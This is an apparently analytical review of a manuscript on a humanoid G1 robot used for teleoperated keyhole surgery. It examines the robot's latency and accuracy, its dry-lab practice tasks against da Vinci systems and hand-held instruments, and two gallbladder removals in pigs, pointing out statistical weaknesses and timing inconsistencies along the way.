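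Surgeons have nevertheless operated on patients with comparable delays. Nankaku and colleagues give an average delay of 155 ms for the transatlantic gallbladder removal of 2001. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* gives an average of 164 ms for four operations between Asia and the Middle East, with no reported effect on any step. The best clinical evidence involves much shorter delays. In *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 patients to remote or local robotic surgery and found remote surgery no less reliable, within a margin of ten percentage points. Their network delays averaged only 20 to 48 ms, not counting any lag in the robot or the video.

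Proposed upper limits on delay vary. *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (2025) describes an experiment in which surgeons found the work significantly harder above 270 ms, and the researchers put the practical limit at 320 ms. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery* (2026), Asif, Javaid and colleagues consider delays under 200 ms ideal and delays of 200 to 320 ms possibly manageable, but warn that claims about remote surgery go beyond the evidence. The G1's delay probably made its surgeon slower and somewhat less precise, but was not long enough to rule out an operation.

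### Accuracy

For the accuracy test, the team commanded the instrument's tip to trace straight lines 100 mm long and circles 80 mm across, three times each. An OptiTrack motion-capture system tracked a reflective marker on the tip.

The team fitted an ideal line or circle to each recorded path and measured how far the path strayed from it. They report the root mean square (RMS) of these deviations, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large ones. They did not compare each path directly with the command because that would have required aligning the cameras' coordinates with the robot's, which they expected to introduce additional errors.

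| | Straight line | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded size | 100 mm long | 80 mm across |
| What the fit could adjust | position and direction | position and tilt, but not radius |
| RMS deviation | 1.30 ± 0.03 mm to the side | 10.40 ± 1.32 mm from the commanded radius |
| RMS deviation out of the plane | not applicable | 1.23 ± 0.14 mm |
| Errors the deviation leaves out | wrong place, direction or length | wrong place or tilt |

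The fitted line passes through the average position of the recorded points, in the direction of their greatest spread. Deviation from it therefore measures straightness. If the tip had drawn a straight line 20 mm from where the software sent it, the deviation would have been zero. The recorded lines were only about 94 mm long, and the 1.30 mm deviation does not include that 6% shortfall.

The circle test is harder to pass because the team fixed the radius at 40 mm, so even a perfectly round circle of the wrong size counts as an error. The RMS deviation was 10.40 mm, about a quarter of the radius, which is very large for work next to a bile duct. The tip could have drawn, for example, a true circle with a radius of about 30 or 50 mm, or an oval roughly 109 mm long and 51 mm wide. The RMS figure alone is not enough to tell which. The shortfall seen in the lines does not explain the deviation,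 because a circle 6% too small would deviate by only 2.4 mm.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the G1 can follow lines to within about a millimetre but is less accurate on curves, though their measurements do not quite establish that difference. Suppose the tip always moved 30% too far from side to side and 30% too little up and down. Straight lines would still come out straight, but circles would become ovals, so the robot could score very well on lines and poorly on circles even if it had no particular trouble with curves.

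The researchers attribute the errors mainly to their model of the instrument, whose dimensions they had to measure by hand. They also blame errors in locating the port with markers, which are magnified because the instrument pivots at the port like a lever. For example, if an instrument had 20 cm of shaft outside the port and 15 cm inside, and the port were 5 mm further from the handle than the software assumed, a commanded 100 mm line would come out about 94 mm long. These lengths are invented, so the match with the measured lines shows only that a small error in the port's position could be enough to explain them.

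The error on the circle varied between repeats by much less than its overall size, which suggests a consistent fault in the model more than random wobble. Three repeats are few to judge by, but if the fault is consistent, better measurements of the instrument could correct much of it.

Liang and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 1 mm for clinical robots, from *Comparing the accuracy of the da Vinci Xi and da Vinci Si* (Ferguson, Pitt and colleagues, 2020). That paper compared the tip's actual position with the position given by the robot's own sensors, and found that the Xi could achieve an average error below 1 mm. The G1's 1.30 mm measures only the straightness of a line, so it doesn't support public claims that the two robots are equally precise.

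### Correcting errors by eye

A surgeon can operate with a robot even if it calculates the positions of its instruments inaccurately. Ferguson and colleagues note that teleoperation depends on faithful relative movements, not absolute accuracy. *Real-time Data Driven Precision Estimator for RAVEN-II Surgical Robot End Effector Position* (2019) makes the same point about a research robot, because the surgeon watches the instrument's tip and corrects its course. The dVRK has similar errors. Its sensors sit beside the motors rather than at the joints, so friction in the cables between the motors and joints makes the calculated joint angles inaccurate, as Cui and colleagues explain.

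Suppose a surgeon wants to move the tip 10 mm and every movement falls short by a quarter. The first movement leaves the tip 2.5 mm from the target. The surgeon sees the gap and moves again, which leaves about 0.6 mm, and a third movement leaves less than 0.2 mm. In practice, the surgeon makes these corrections in one continuous movement.

Each correction takes time, however. The surgeon has to wait, perhaps 200 ms on the G1, for the picture to show the result, and then needs about as long again to react. Inaccuracy means the surgeon has to make more corrections, and delay makes each one slower. Liang and colleagues say that this combination demands more skill from the operator.

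The laparoscope points into the abdomen, so the surgeon also cannot see the outside of the port and correct the shaft if it pushes against the abdominal wall there. The bench tests tracked only the instrument's tip, and the manuscript reports no measurements of sideways movement or force at the port.

These errors would matter much more without a surgeon to correct them. Software can use the laparoscope's picture to correct the position of the parts it shows. But Joglekar, Liu and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the pig study, point out in *Stable Tracking-in-the-Loop Control* that errors arising outside the body stay out of view. They designed a controller that remains stable despite such errors, but for cable-driven surgical robots. On the G1, the wrist, the mount and the instrument's handle are all outside the body, so a version of the robot that worked without a surgeon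 would need a better model of these parts or sensors to track them.

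## Practice tasks with surgeons and novices

A surgeon can correct a robot's errors by eye only if the robot is quick and accurate enough. Liang and colleagues tested this in the dry lab by comparing the G1 with a da Vinci system and with hand-held instruments in two tasks, a ring transfer and a peg transfer. On average, people made fewer errors with the G1 than with the hand-held instruments in both tasks, and they were also faster in the peg transfer. But the hand-held instruments were unusually difficult to use, so the results do not show that the humanoid outperforms ordinary keyhole surgery.

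Each person used the three platforms in random order, so that tiredness and practice would not always favour the same one. Everyone had about five minutes to get used to each platform before starting. The timer started when an instrument touched the first object.

Participants passed the instruments through the rigid openings of a training box, both with the G1 and by hand, so the tasks could not show whether the G1 would drag on a patient's abdominal wall.

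### Moving rings

The ring-transfer board had four pegs in a square, 40 mm apart, and two rubber rings. Short pieces of straw raised the rings off the board so the jaws could grip them. Each participant lifted a ring with one instrument, passed it to the other and placed it on the opposite peg, then did the same with the second ring. Twelve participants were novices with no medical training and six were surgeons. The comparison robot was the dVRK.

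The team gave penalty points for each error rather than failing anyone, with more points for errors it considered more serious. The table gives the penalties and the average number of errors each person made over all their trials.

| Error | Penalty | Humanoid | dVRK | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to pick up a ring | 2 | 5.44 | 3.17 | 6.11 |
| Stretching a ring on a peg | 2 | 2.39 | 0.78 | 5.17 |
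| Stretching a ring during the hand-over | 4 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Dropping a ring away from the pegs | 5 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Hitting a peg, the board or the other instrument | 3 | 3.33 | 7.44 | 7.17 |
| Displacing a straw | 3 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

The average results per trial were as follows:

| | Humanoid | dVRK | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty points, everyone | 4.53 | 4.59 | 7.03 |
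| Penalty points, novices | 5.49 | 5.00 | 7.91 |
| Penalty points, surgeons | 2.61 | 3.77 | 5.26 |
| Time, everyone | 74.67 s | 43.01 s | 64.22 s |
| Time, novices | 89.23 s | 45.37 s | 75.43 s |
| Time, surgeons | 45.5 s | 38.3 s | 41.8 s |

Overall, the 18 participants incurred about a third fewer penalty points with the G1 than when working by hand. If the two platforms were really equal, the chance of a difference at least that large would be 0.014 (the *p*-value). But participants were slowest on the G1, partly because of its delay. They took 10 seconds longer than by hand, which could be chance (*p* = 0.19), and 32 seconds longer than on the dVRK, which was not. All 12 novices were slower on the G1 than on the dVRK. This follows from the *p*-value of 0.00049, the lowest possible for 12 people in this statistical test, which occurs only when all 12 differ in the same direction.

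The results are less certain for novices and surgeons taken separately. Liang and colleagues say novices made substantially fewer errors on the G1 than by hand, but that difference could be chance (*p* = 0.09). They also emphasise that surgeons made their fewest errors on the G1. The surgeons' difference between the G1 and working by hand is probably real (*p* is about 0.04), but with only six surgeons, the difference between the G1 and the dVRK could easily be chance (*p* is about 0.08). Liang and colleagues report 45 such comparisons across the two tasks and mention no correction for making so many. If the platforms were all equally good, about two of the 45 would still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 on average.

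The tie between the G1 and the dVRK also depends on how much a collision matters. People using the G1 collided with things less than half as often, but they more often failed to pick up rings or stretched them, and they dropped them four times as often. Without the collisions, each person would have had about 24 penalty points in total on the G1, 12 on the dVRK and 31 by hand. The authors do not explain why the G1 had so few collisions. People may have moved more cautiously with a slower robot.

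Scoring each collision at three points is debatable, since bumping a plastic peg is harmless but bumping the liver with a closed instrument may not be. The G1 did worse than the dVRK on failed grasps and overstretched rings, which in surgery would mean handling tissue repeatedly and pulling too hard on it.

### Overlap with the earlier study

The team had already used the same ring task, with the same penalties, in its 2025 paper *LapSurgie*. In that study, Liang and colleagues tested 12 novices and two surgeons. The novices averaged 5.78 penalty points and 99.7 seconds on the G1, compared with 5.49 points and 89.2 seconds in the 2026 manuscript. Novices' averages on the dVRK and by hand differ by less than 4% between the two papers. Two separate groups of 12 novices would be unlikely to match this closely on all three platforms, so the later study probably reuses most or all of the earlier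 novices' results.

However, *LapSurgie* reports eight trials per person on each platform, after two practice runs, while the 2026 manuscript reports six. If the team dropped each novice's first two trials, that would account for the difference. It might also explain why the manuscript's averages are all slightly lower, since people usually improve with practice.

But the error counts do not fit six trials per person. Errors on the G1 add up to an average of about 34 penalty points per person. At 4.53 points per trial, that is about 7.5 trials, and the same calculation for working by hand also gives about 7.5. Eight trials for each novice and six for each surgeon would fit well. All of this is inferred from the published tables. The 2026 manuscript does not cite *LapSurgie* or explain the overlap or the number of trials.

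The two surgeons in *LapSurgie* averaged 71 seconds on the G1, whereas the six in the later study averaged about 46. If the six include the first two, the other four must have averaged about 33 seconds, less than half the first two's average. Those four may have been more skilled, or the system may have improved. The team changed at least one detail, the range over which the jaws open. The later averages may therefore combine results from two versions of the system, and if so, they could understate how well the newer version performs.

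### The peg transfer

The second task comes from the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) exam. General surgery trainees have had to pass the FLS exam since 2010 to qualify for the American Board of Surgery's certifying exam, according to Cassera, Zheng and Swanstrom in *Data Based Self Study Guidelines for the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery Examination*. The task uses a pegboard with 12 pegs, and six rubber objects start on one side. The surgeon lifts each object with one instrument, passes it in mid-air to the other and places it on the far side, then moves all six back the same way.

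Eight junior and five senior surgeons took part in San Diego. This time the comparison robot was the da Vinci Xi. Liang and colleagues counted drops, accidental collisions and failed pick-ups as errors.

| | Humanoid | da Vinci Xi | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, everyone | 560.1 s | 118.2 s | 877.8 s |
| Time, junior surgeons | 765.1 s | 146.7 s | 1,234.2 s |
| Time, senior surgeons | 273.0 s | 78.4 s | 450.2 s |
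| Errors, everyone | 6.25 | 1.33 | about 17.5 |
| Balanced score, everyone | 85.39 | 97.67 | 70.47 |
| Balanced score, junior surgeons | 79.54 | 96.94 | 57.86 |
| Balanced score, senior surgeons | 93.57 | 98.69 | 85.61 |

The Xi was almost five times as fast as the G1, whereas the dVRK had been less than twice as fast in the ring task. Liang and colleagues think the gap grew because the Xi is a mature commercial product and the dVRK is a research system. The task could also be responsible, because peg transfer needs more varied wrist movements, which the G1 has to make through the instrument's handle. The team changed the robot, the task and most of the participants together, so it could not separate these explanations.

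People who used both methods were about 290 seconds faster on average with the G1 than by hand (*p* = 0.02), and they made far fewer errors. The evidence is weaker for the senior surgeons, the group most like the person who would operate on the pigs. They also did better on average with the G1, but there were only five of them, so the differences in time, errors and score could all be due to chance.

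The averages also leave some people out. With all eight junior and five senior surgeons included, the G1's average time would have been 576 seconds. The published figure of 560.1 seconds exactly matches the average for seven juniors and five seniors. The Xi's average also implies 12 people, and the average for working by hand implies 11, with only six juniors.

The statistical tests fit these numbers. The *p*-value for the difference in errors between the G1 and working by hand is 0.00098, the lowest the test can give for 11 people. If 11 people took part, every one of them made fewer errors with the G1, which is stronger evidence than the averages alone.

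Liang and colleagues do not explain the missing results, which again can only be inferred from the tables. They mention "valid trials" without saying what made a trial invalid. If the missing juniors gave up because they couldn't finish by hand, the true result for working by hand was worse than 877.8 seconds. If an instrument broke or someone had to leave early, the omissions may make little difference.

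### How the balanced score works

The usual score for peg transfer is

300 − *t* − 10*e*

where *t* is the time in seconds and *e* the number of errors. The 300 comes from the exam's five-minute limit. Kanitra, Khogali-Jakary and colleagues (2021), in *Transference of skills in robotic vs. laparoscopic simulation*, count only objects that are dropped out of view or never transferred as errors. The San Diego team's definition is stricter, because it includes collisions and failed pick-ups.

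With the team's error counts, the formula gives average scores of about +168 for the Xi, −323 for the G1 and −752 for working by hand. Even the senior surgeons would have averaged about −1 on the G1. Liang and colleagues replaced the formula with a "balanced" score from 0 to 100 because they decided negative scores would be hard to interpret.

They first put the time and the errors on a common scale, on which the best trial in the study counts as 0 and the worst as 1:

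*t*′ = (*t* − *t*min) / (*t*max − *t*min)

*e*′ = (*e* − *e*min) / (*e*max − *e*min)

The score then gives the two equal weight:

*S* = 100 × (1 − (*t*′ + *e*′)/2)

Scores could range from 0, for a trial that was both the slowest and the least accurate, to 100, for one that was both the fastest and the most accurate. The manuscript defines *e* here as the number of drops, but the published scores fit the formula only if *e* includes all three kinds of error.

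The authors do not report the best and worst values, but the group averages are enough to work them out. The slowest trial took about 2,630 seconds longer than the fastest, and the least accurate trial had about 63 more errors than the most accurate. At least one surgeon therefore spent around 45 minutes on an exercise with a five-minute limit.

These extreme trials stretch the scale so far that the scores make the two robots look much closer than they were. Taking ten minutes longer lowers a score by only about 11 points. The G1 took on average over seven minutes longer than the Xi, which lowered its score by about 8 points, and its extra errors lowered it by another 4. Together, these account for the difference between the G1's 85 and the Xi's 98.

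The balanced score also penalizes errors more heavily. One error counts as much as about 42 extra seconds, compared with 10 in the usual formula. The 42-second figure depends on the slowest and least accurate trials. A different set of participants would have produced a different figure, so the balanced scores can't be compared with those from other studies. The three platforms still finish in the same order under both formulas.

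### Did the humanoid beat operating by hand?

Liang and colleagues write that in peg transfer the humanoid was "outperforming manual operation in both time and error". This is true of the instruments they tested, but the people working by hand used wristed instruments like those attached to the robot, not the straight ones common in laparoscopic surgery. The group had noted in *LapSurgie* that such tools take extensive training, and the participants had about five minutes.

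Surgeons normally do this exercise much faster with straight instruments. Cassera and colleagues analysed 1,048 exams that final-year trainees took in 2010 and found an average time of 84 seconds. The *Technical Skills Proficiency-Based Training Curriculum* (2014) from SAGES, the surgical society behind the exam, sets a target of 48 seconds with no object dropped out of view. That target is the average time of two experts. Complete novices needed an average of 57 attempts to meet the curriculum's standard.

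People in two other studies were also much faster than the senior surgeons in San Diego, who took 450 seconds by hand, more than five times as long as the final-year trainees. The 40 students whom Kanitra and colleagues tested had no experience of keyhole surgery, but after practising they averaged 219 on the usual score, which means their average time was at most 81 seconds. In *Initial adaptation and surgical performance of the hinotori™ robotic system*, Iwabuchi, Okata and colleagues (2025) tested ten paediatric surgeons in a box the size of a baby's abdomen. Their median scores by hand ranged from 174 to 198.5 over three rounds, so their median times were at most 126 seconds.

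The same senior surgeons took an ordinary 78 seconds on the Xi, so neither the board nor the participants can explain this result. The hand-held instruments are the likely cause. Liang and colleagues do not say what view participants had when working by hand. If they watched a flat screen while the robots' operators saw in depth, they would have been at a further disadvantage.

Bereuter, Ceron Malpica and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the instrument directly in *Comparison of learning curves and cross-over effects using articulating laparoscopic instruments*. They randomly assigned 53 medical students to train with either straight instruments or the ArtiSential, the brand that the San Diego team attached to the G1. Each student practiced peg transfer in three half-hour sessions, then tried the other type of instrument.

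| Participants | Instruments | Typical peg-transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| Final-year trainees (Cassera and colleagues) | straight, by hand | 84 s |
| Students trained with straight instruments (Bereuter and colleagues) | straight, by hand | 83 s |
| Students trained with the ArtiSential (Bereuter and colleagues) | ArtiSential, by hand | 167 s |
| Students trained with straight instruments (Bereuter and colleagues) | ArtiSential, by hand | 413 s |
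| Senior surgeons (Liang and colleagues) | wristed, by hand | 450 s |
| Senior surgeons (Liang and colleagues) | wristed, on the G1 | 273 s |
| Senior surgeons (Liang and colleagues) | da Vinci Xi | 78 s |

Students who had trained only with straight instruments took about five times as long when they switched to the ArtiSential. Their median time of 413 seconds was close to the mean of 450 seconds that senior surgeons took by hand in San Diego. Medians and means aren't directly comparable, and experienced surgeons may adapt differently, but the similarity suggests that the surgeons' main problem was that the instrument was unfamiliar.

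After the peg transfer, the five senior surgeons rated how demanding each platform was, and their ratings were consistent with these results. The manuscript does not state the scale, but it was presumably 1 to 10, as in *LapSurgie*. Higher numbers are better for performance and worse for every other measure.

| | Humanoid | da Vinci Xi | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5.4 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
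| Physical demand | 4.4 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| Time pressure | 4.0 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| Effort | 5.6 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Frustration | 4.2 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Overall performance | 6.0 | 9.2 | 3.4 |

The senior surgeons probably didn't know the instruments well, since they found a basic training exercise this frustrating. In the study by Bereuter and colleagues, students who had trained with straight instruments also found the work far more demanding when they switched instruments, and their median workload score rose from 42 to 131.

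The San Diego comparison still shows that the robot, console and software help a great deal when someone has not learned to use a wristed instrument, because people used such instruments both by hand and through the G1. The software took over the awkward corrections at the handle, and surgeons who already knew the da Vinci also benefited from familiar controls. A hospital choosing between the G1 and ordinary keyhole surgery would need a different comparison, with straight instruments and surgeons who use them every day. Judging by the times above, the G1 would take more than three times as long as a final-year trainee working by hand.

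Practice could narrow that gap, since people also had only about five minutes to get used to the G1. After an hour and a half of training, the students in Dresden did the peg transfer with a hand-held ArtiSential in 167 seconds, over 100 seconds faster than the senior surgeons did with the robot. Nobody has yet measured how much the G1's operators would improve with the same training.

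## The two operations on live pigs

The practice tasks could not show whether the humanoid would work inside a living body, so the team then operated on two pigs. In both, the surgeon reached the critical view of safety and freed the gallbladder from the liver using the robot. The second operation was much faster than the first, but some of the published timings are inconsistent, and Liang and colleagues do not report the total time for either operation.

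### Preparing the animal and the robot

The operations took place at the university's surgical simulation centre, which has fully equipped operating rooms. The university's animal care committee approved the operations. A licensed veterinarian anaesthetised and monitored each pig, and centre staff helped clean and drape it before the first cut. Liang and colleagues do not say when they operated, how much time passed between the two operations, or how big the pigs were.

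Attending surgeons and clinical fellows (doctors training further in a specialty) placed the four ports in the usual layout for a robot-assisted gallbladder removal, although the bench tests had suggested that surgeons would need to adapt that layout to the G1's reach. Once the robot's head camera had located the ports, surgeons and engineers positioned the G1 at the bedside. They repeatedly adjusted where it stood and how its instruments lined up with the ports until it could move the instruments far enough. The manuscript gives no duration for this.

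The robot was in a harness during both operations, which the authors describe as a precaution that the system does not need to work. That may be true, but the operations did not test whether a free-standing G1 is safe beside an operating table. If a 35 kg robot fell with two instruments inside a patient, it could do serious damage.

### Who did what

A person or a robot controlled by a person did every step, and people working directly at the table did much of the operation.

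| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | Veterinarian |
| Placing the ports | Attending surgeons and clinical fellows |
| Positioning the robot | Surgeons and engineers |
| Holding the camera and retracting tissue | Human assistant, apart from a brief interval in case 1 when a second humanoid did it |
| Cleaning the camera and adjusting instruments | Human assistant |
| Dissecting to the critical view of safety | Console surgeon, through the G1 |
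| Clipping the duct and closing off the artery | A person at the table, with hand-held instruments |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | Console surgeon, through the G1 |

The bedside assistant was either another senior surgeon or a fellow experienced in keyhole surgery. A less experienced assistant might have made the operation slower or more dangerous, so the results partly reflect the assistant's skill.

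The second humanoid did this work only briefly. Liang and colleagues don't say how long it held the camera, at which stage or how well. The operations therefore give very little evidence about whether a humanoid could replace the assistant, and they don't support UC San Diego's description of one operation as the work of a robot-robot team.

Because no clip applier would fit the robot, staff moved one of its arms aside and left the other in place. Someone, presumably the bedside assistant, then clipped the duct and tied or clipped off the artery by ordinary laparoscopy. The manuscript does not identify who did this, who cut the two structures afterwards, or who took the gallbladder out through a port. The robot then went back to work on the liver bed, the surface of the liver to which the gallbladder is attached.

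Clipping takes only a few minutes, but a clip on the wrong duct can cause the injury surgeons most fear in this operation. The console surgeon used the robot to prepare the anatomy for clipping, and a person at the table placed the clips.

### Who sat at the console?

The manuscript attributes both operations to one senior surgeon, while the university's article suggests that both Liu and Broderick operated. Other published accounts also disagree. A photo caption in Healthcare in Europe's *Humanoid robot team shows promise for surgery* places Liu at the controls, but Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, says Broderick operated the humanoid. Shi (2026), in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*, reports that two surgeons controlled the robot.

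One possible explanation is that Liu controlled one robot and Broderick the other, so both could truthfully say they had operated a humanoid. The console surgeon had a handle in each hand, so someone else probably controlled the second robot while it held the camera. The manuscript does not identify the second robot's operator, and the photographs could also come from a rehearsal.

How to interpret the timings depends on who operated on each pig. The second operation may have been faster because the same surgeon had gained practice from the first, or because the surgeons swapped places and a different person was at the console.

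### From first movement to freed gallbladder

The team divided each operation into four stages. The first lasted from when the surgeon started using the robot until dissection began, and was presumably spent mostly on positioning the instruments and arranging the tissue. In the second, the surgeon dissected the hepatocystic triangle until the critical view was secure. The third stage was clipping, and the fourth was freeing the gallbladder from the liver.

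Active console time is the time the surgeon spent operating through the robot, excluding pauses. A deployment is an instance of the team recalibrating the robot or moving it relative to the ports. Times are in minutes and seconds.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active console time | 56:15 | 31:59 | −24:16 |
| Start of robot use to start of dissection | 4:31 | 2:12 | −2:19 |
| Start of dissection to critical view | 15:42 | 6:19 | −9:23 |
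| Critical view to end of clipping | 4:04 | 3:19 | −0:45 |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 | −8:50 |
| Deployments | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Major pauses (over 3 minutes) | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Minor pauses (under 1 minute) | 7 | 4 | −3 |

Separating the gallbladder from the liver bed took more than half of the time in both operations, though this stage would probably be slow in a pig with any instrument. The surgeon improved most in the dissection before clipping, which took 60% less time in the second pig.

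During minor pauses, the assistant cleaned the camera or adjusted an instrument. Liang and colleagues regard these pauses as a normal part of keyhole surgery rather than a fault of the humanoid. During major pauses, the team changed instruments, recalibrated the robot or moved it. They stopped to recalibrate when the estimated position of a port had drifted too far, the view was poor, an instrument behaved unexpectedly or the surgeon asked to stop. The robot held its instruments steady in the meantime, but Liang and colleagues do not say whether staff first moved the tips clear of the tissue, which would keep moving as the pig breathed. The team checked that the system was working before the surgeon resumed.

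Liu told Cockerill that the experience resembled the early days of robotic surgery, including "instrument collision, signal delay, and a need for constant repositioning". The team's table includes counts of repositioning but not of collisions. In the ring task, people had collided with things less than half as often on the G1 as on the dVRK. Collision counts from the operations would help show whether the G1 kept that advantage in a live animal.

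### Bleeding, spilled bile and the rules for stopping

In case 2, a little bile leaked and the liver bed bled. Suction and electrocautery, which seals small vessels with heat from an electric current, dealt with both. Liang and colleagues describe case 1 as free of "major intraoperative complications", which does not rule out minor ones. They do not report how much blood either pig lost.

Neither problem is strong evidence against the robot. Most of the surgeons in the KeyLoop trial punctured the gallbladder in every pig they operated on by hand. Bile also leaks fairly often when surgeons use purpose-built robots on people. *A single-center experience of over 300 cases of single-incision robotic cholecystectomy* reports that bile spilled in 15 of 118 patients whose surgeons used the da Vinci Si or Xi, and in 9 of 216 whose surgeons used the da Vinci SP, which works through a single port.

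The team decided in advance to abandon the robot and finish by conventional laparoscopic or open surgery if the animal's circulation became unstable, if a poor view or too little room made it unsafe for the surgeon to continue, or if a technical limitation of the robot prevented safe completion. None of this happened in either operation.

These criteria leave a lot to the surgeons' judgement. As the manuscript describes them, they set no limit on the length of the operation or the number of recalibrations, so a robot could need any number of interruptions and still avoid conversion. The missing clip applier was also a technical limitation, since the robot could not have finished the operation without help from someone with hand-held instruments. The team had planned for that help and reasonably did not count it as a conversion, but the manuscript's description of both cases as "completed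 robotically" should be qualified to mention it.

### Timings that do not add up

In case 1, the four stages add up to 56:15, the published active console time. In case 2, they add up to 34:58, which is 2:59 longer than the published 31:59.

The hand clipping may explain the difference. Liang and colleagues define active console time as the time when the surgeon directly moved instruments with the humanoid, so strictly it should exclude the clipping. Without that stage, case 2 comes to 31:39, one digit away from 31:59. Perhaps the team left the clipping out of the total for case 2 and then made a typing error. One of the stage times could also be wrong. The published changes between the two cases all match the printed figures, so the mistake must have come before the team calculated those changes.

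If the team did leave the clipping out of case 2, the two totals do not measure the same thing, because the total for case 1 includes it. Treating both cases alike gives these results:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 56:15 | 31:59 | 43% |
| With hand clipping in both | 56:15 | 34:58 | 38% |
| Without hand clipping in either | 52:11 | 31:39 | 39% |

The second operation was therefore about two-fifths faster, slightly less than the published totals imply. These figures come from the authors' manuscript, and the version in *Nature* may differ in detail.

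It may be reasonable to count the clipping as console time, because one of the robot's arms stayed in place and the console surgeon may have used it to hold tissue while a colleague applied the clips. But Liang and colleagues also list the clipping among the steps whose speed, they say, highlights the robot's "fidelity and precise instrument control", and how fast a person clips a duct by hand is not evidence of either.

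The number of major pauses is also puzzling. Liang and colleagues write that they classified instrument changes and redeployments, which typically took at least three minutes, as major pauses. There should then be at least as many major pauses as redeployments, and probably more because of the instrument changes. But the table lists eight deployments and two major pauses in case 1, and four deployments and three major pauses in case 2.

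If the team counted the initial set-up as a deployment, that would explain part of the gap, because set-up came before anyone was operating and so would not have been a pause. Case 2 would then have three redeployments and three major pauses, which match as long as no instrument change took more than three minutes. Case 1 would still have seven redeployments and only two major pauses. The team may have recalibrated several times during one long pause, or some redeployments may have taken between one and three minutes, a length for which the table has no category.

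The two counts also lead to different conclusions about how much the system improved. Deployments halved from the first pig to the second, but major pauses rose from two to three. If long pauses are what make the robot impractical, as the authors suggest, the second operation was no better by number of pauses. The manuscript does not give their lengths, so the total pause time could have been shorter or longer than in the first operation.

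### How long did the operations take?

Active console time does not include time spent placing the ports, positioning the robot or pausing. UC San Diego says the operations took "much longer" than they would have with specialised surgical robots because the team had to recalibrate several times, but it gives no figure.

If the stage times in the table are correct, case 1 took more than 62 minutes from the surgeon's first movement to the freed gallbladder, and case 2 took more than 44. These totals include the major pauses, which added more than 6 minutes to case 1 (two pauses) and more than 9 to case 2 (three pauses). If each of the eight deployments in case 1 took at least three minutes, the deployments alone would account for at least 24 minutes.

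Operations on people give a rough idea of how long the pig operations took in total. In the 118 operations with the da Vinci Si or Xi, surgeons spent an average of 30 minutes at the console out of a total of 61. Console time was a smaller share in one hospital's first ten operations with another surgical robot, the Dexter. Those took an average of 131 minutes from first cut to last stitch, including 49 at the console, according to *IDEAL–compliant implementation of the Dexter® surgical robot in cholecystectomy*. If similar proportions applied to the pigs, case 1 would have lasted about two to two and a half hours, and case 2 about 70 to 95 minutes. These are only guesses, and the G1's repeated recalibrations could have made the operations longer.

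Commercial robots also need set-up time for docking, when staff bring the robot to the table and connect its arms to the ports. Docking took an average of 7.5 minutes with the da Vinci Si or Xi and 11 minutes in the first ten Dexter operations. In case 2, the G1's total set-up time may not have been much longer, but some of it came in the middle of the operation, when the surgeon had to stop work with the pig's abdomen inflated and its tissues partly dissected.

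### Was the surgeon fast?

Liang and colleagues call the active console time "efficient" and say the surgeon performed the main steps rapidly. The times are within the range for robotic surgery on people. *Optimizing robotic cholecystectomy* reports an average console time of 57 minutes for 131 patients, almost the same as in case 1. But 47% of those patients had complicating factors such as earlier major abdominal surgery, whereas the pigs presumably had healthy gallbladders. Experienced surgeons in the KeyLoop trial typically removed a pig's gallbladder by hand in about seven minutes.

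The table below compares the pig operations, stage by stage, with tests of another surgical robot, the Versius, on dead dogs. The dog times come from *Primarily Gasless Robot-Assisted Cholecystectomy in Dogs*, which reports a single time for exposing and dissecting the anatomy, so the table combines the first two stages of each pig operation.

| | G1, case 1 | G1, case 2 | Versius, dog cadavers |
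|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure and dissection | 20:13 | 8:31 | about 10 to 15 minutes |
| Clipping | 4:04 | 3:19 | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 | 12 to 18 minutes |

At the first stage, the G1's surgeon was slower than the Versius team in case 1 and faster in case 2. At the liver bed, the surgeon was slower in both cases. The difference in animals may explain some of that, because a dead dog does not bleed and a pig's gallbladder is hard to separate from the liver. The comparison suggests that the surgeon worked at a reasonable pace when the G1 was ready to use, but the team would have to operate on similar pigs with the G1 and a surgical robot to show how the two compare.

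### Why was the second operation faster?

The surgeon may have become better at using the robot. In the peg-transfer task, surgeons with only five minutes of practice had been much slower on the G1 than on the da Vinci Xi, so there was plenty of room to improve. An hour of careful dissection in the first pig was probably good training for the second. Surgeons in the KeyLoop trial also became faster from one pig to the next.

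Four fewer deployments suggest that the team may also have improved the set-up, by finding a better position for the robot or calibrating it more accurately. This could have reduced console time as well as interruptions, because surgeons work more slowly when an instrument is near the limit of its reach or doesn't go exactly where they direct it.

Early experience with the Dexter suggests that staff improve at set-up before surgeons improve at the console. The second ten operations were on average 31 minutes shorter than the first ten. Docking took 4 minutes less, but console time fell by only about 5 minutes, which could be chance. In San Diego, console time excluding clipping fell by more than 20 minutes from the first operation to the second. Either the G1 is much harder than the Dexter to use at first, which is plausible, or something besides practice made the second operation faster.

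The second pig may have been easier. Gallbladder removals take very different amounts of time, even with the same robot and an experienced team. The busiest team in *Optimizing robotic cholecystectomy* took from 16 to 112 minutes at the console. With the da Vinci Si or Xi, console times had a standard deviation of about 15 minutes. If those times followed a bell curve, the second of two randomly chosen operations would be at least 21 minutes faster than the first about one time in six, without any learning. Healthy pigs probably vary less than patients, so chance is a less likely explanation here, but two animals are too few to rule it out.

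An easier pig should have sped up the clipping, which was done by hand, as well as the stages that the surgeon performed through the robot. Clipping became 18% faster, but the robotic stages became 39% faster, which suggests that the surgeon or the set-up also improved. This is weak evidence, because clipping took only about four minutes to begin with, and some of that must have been spent moving the robot's arm out of the way.

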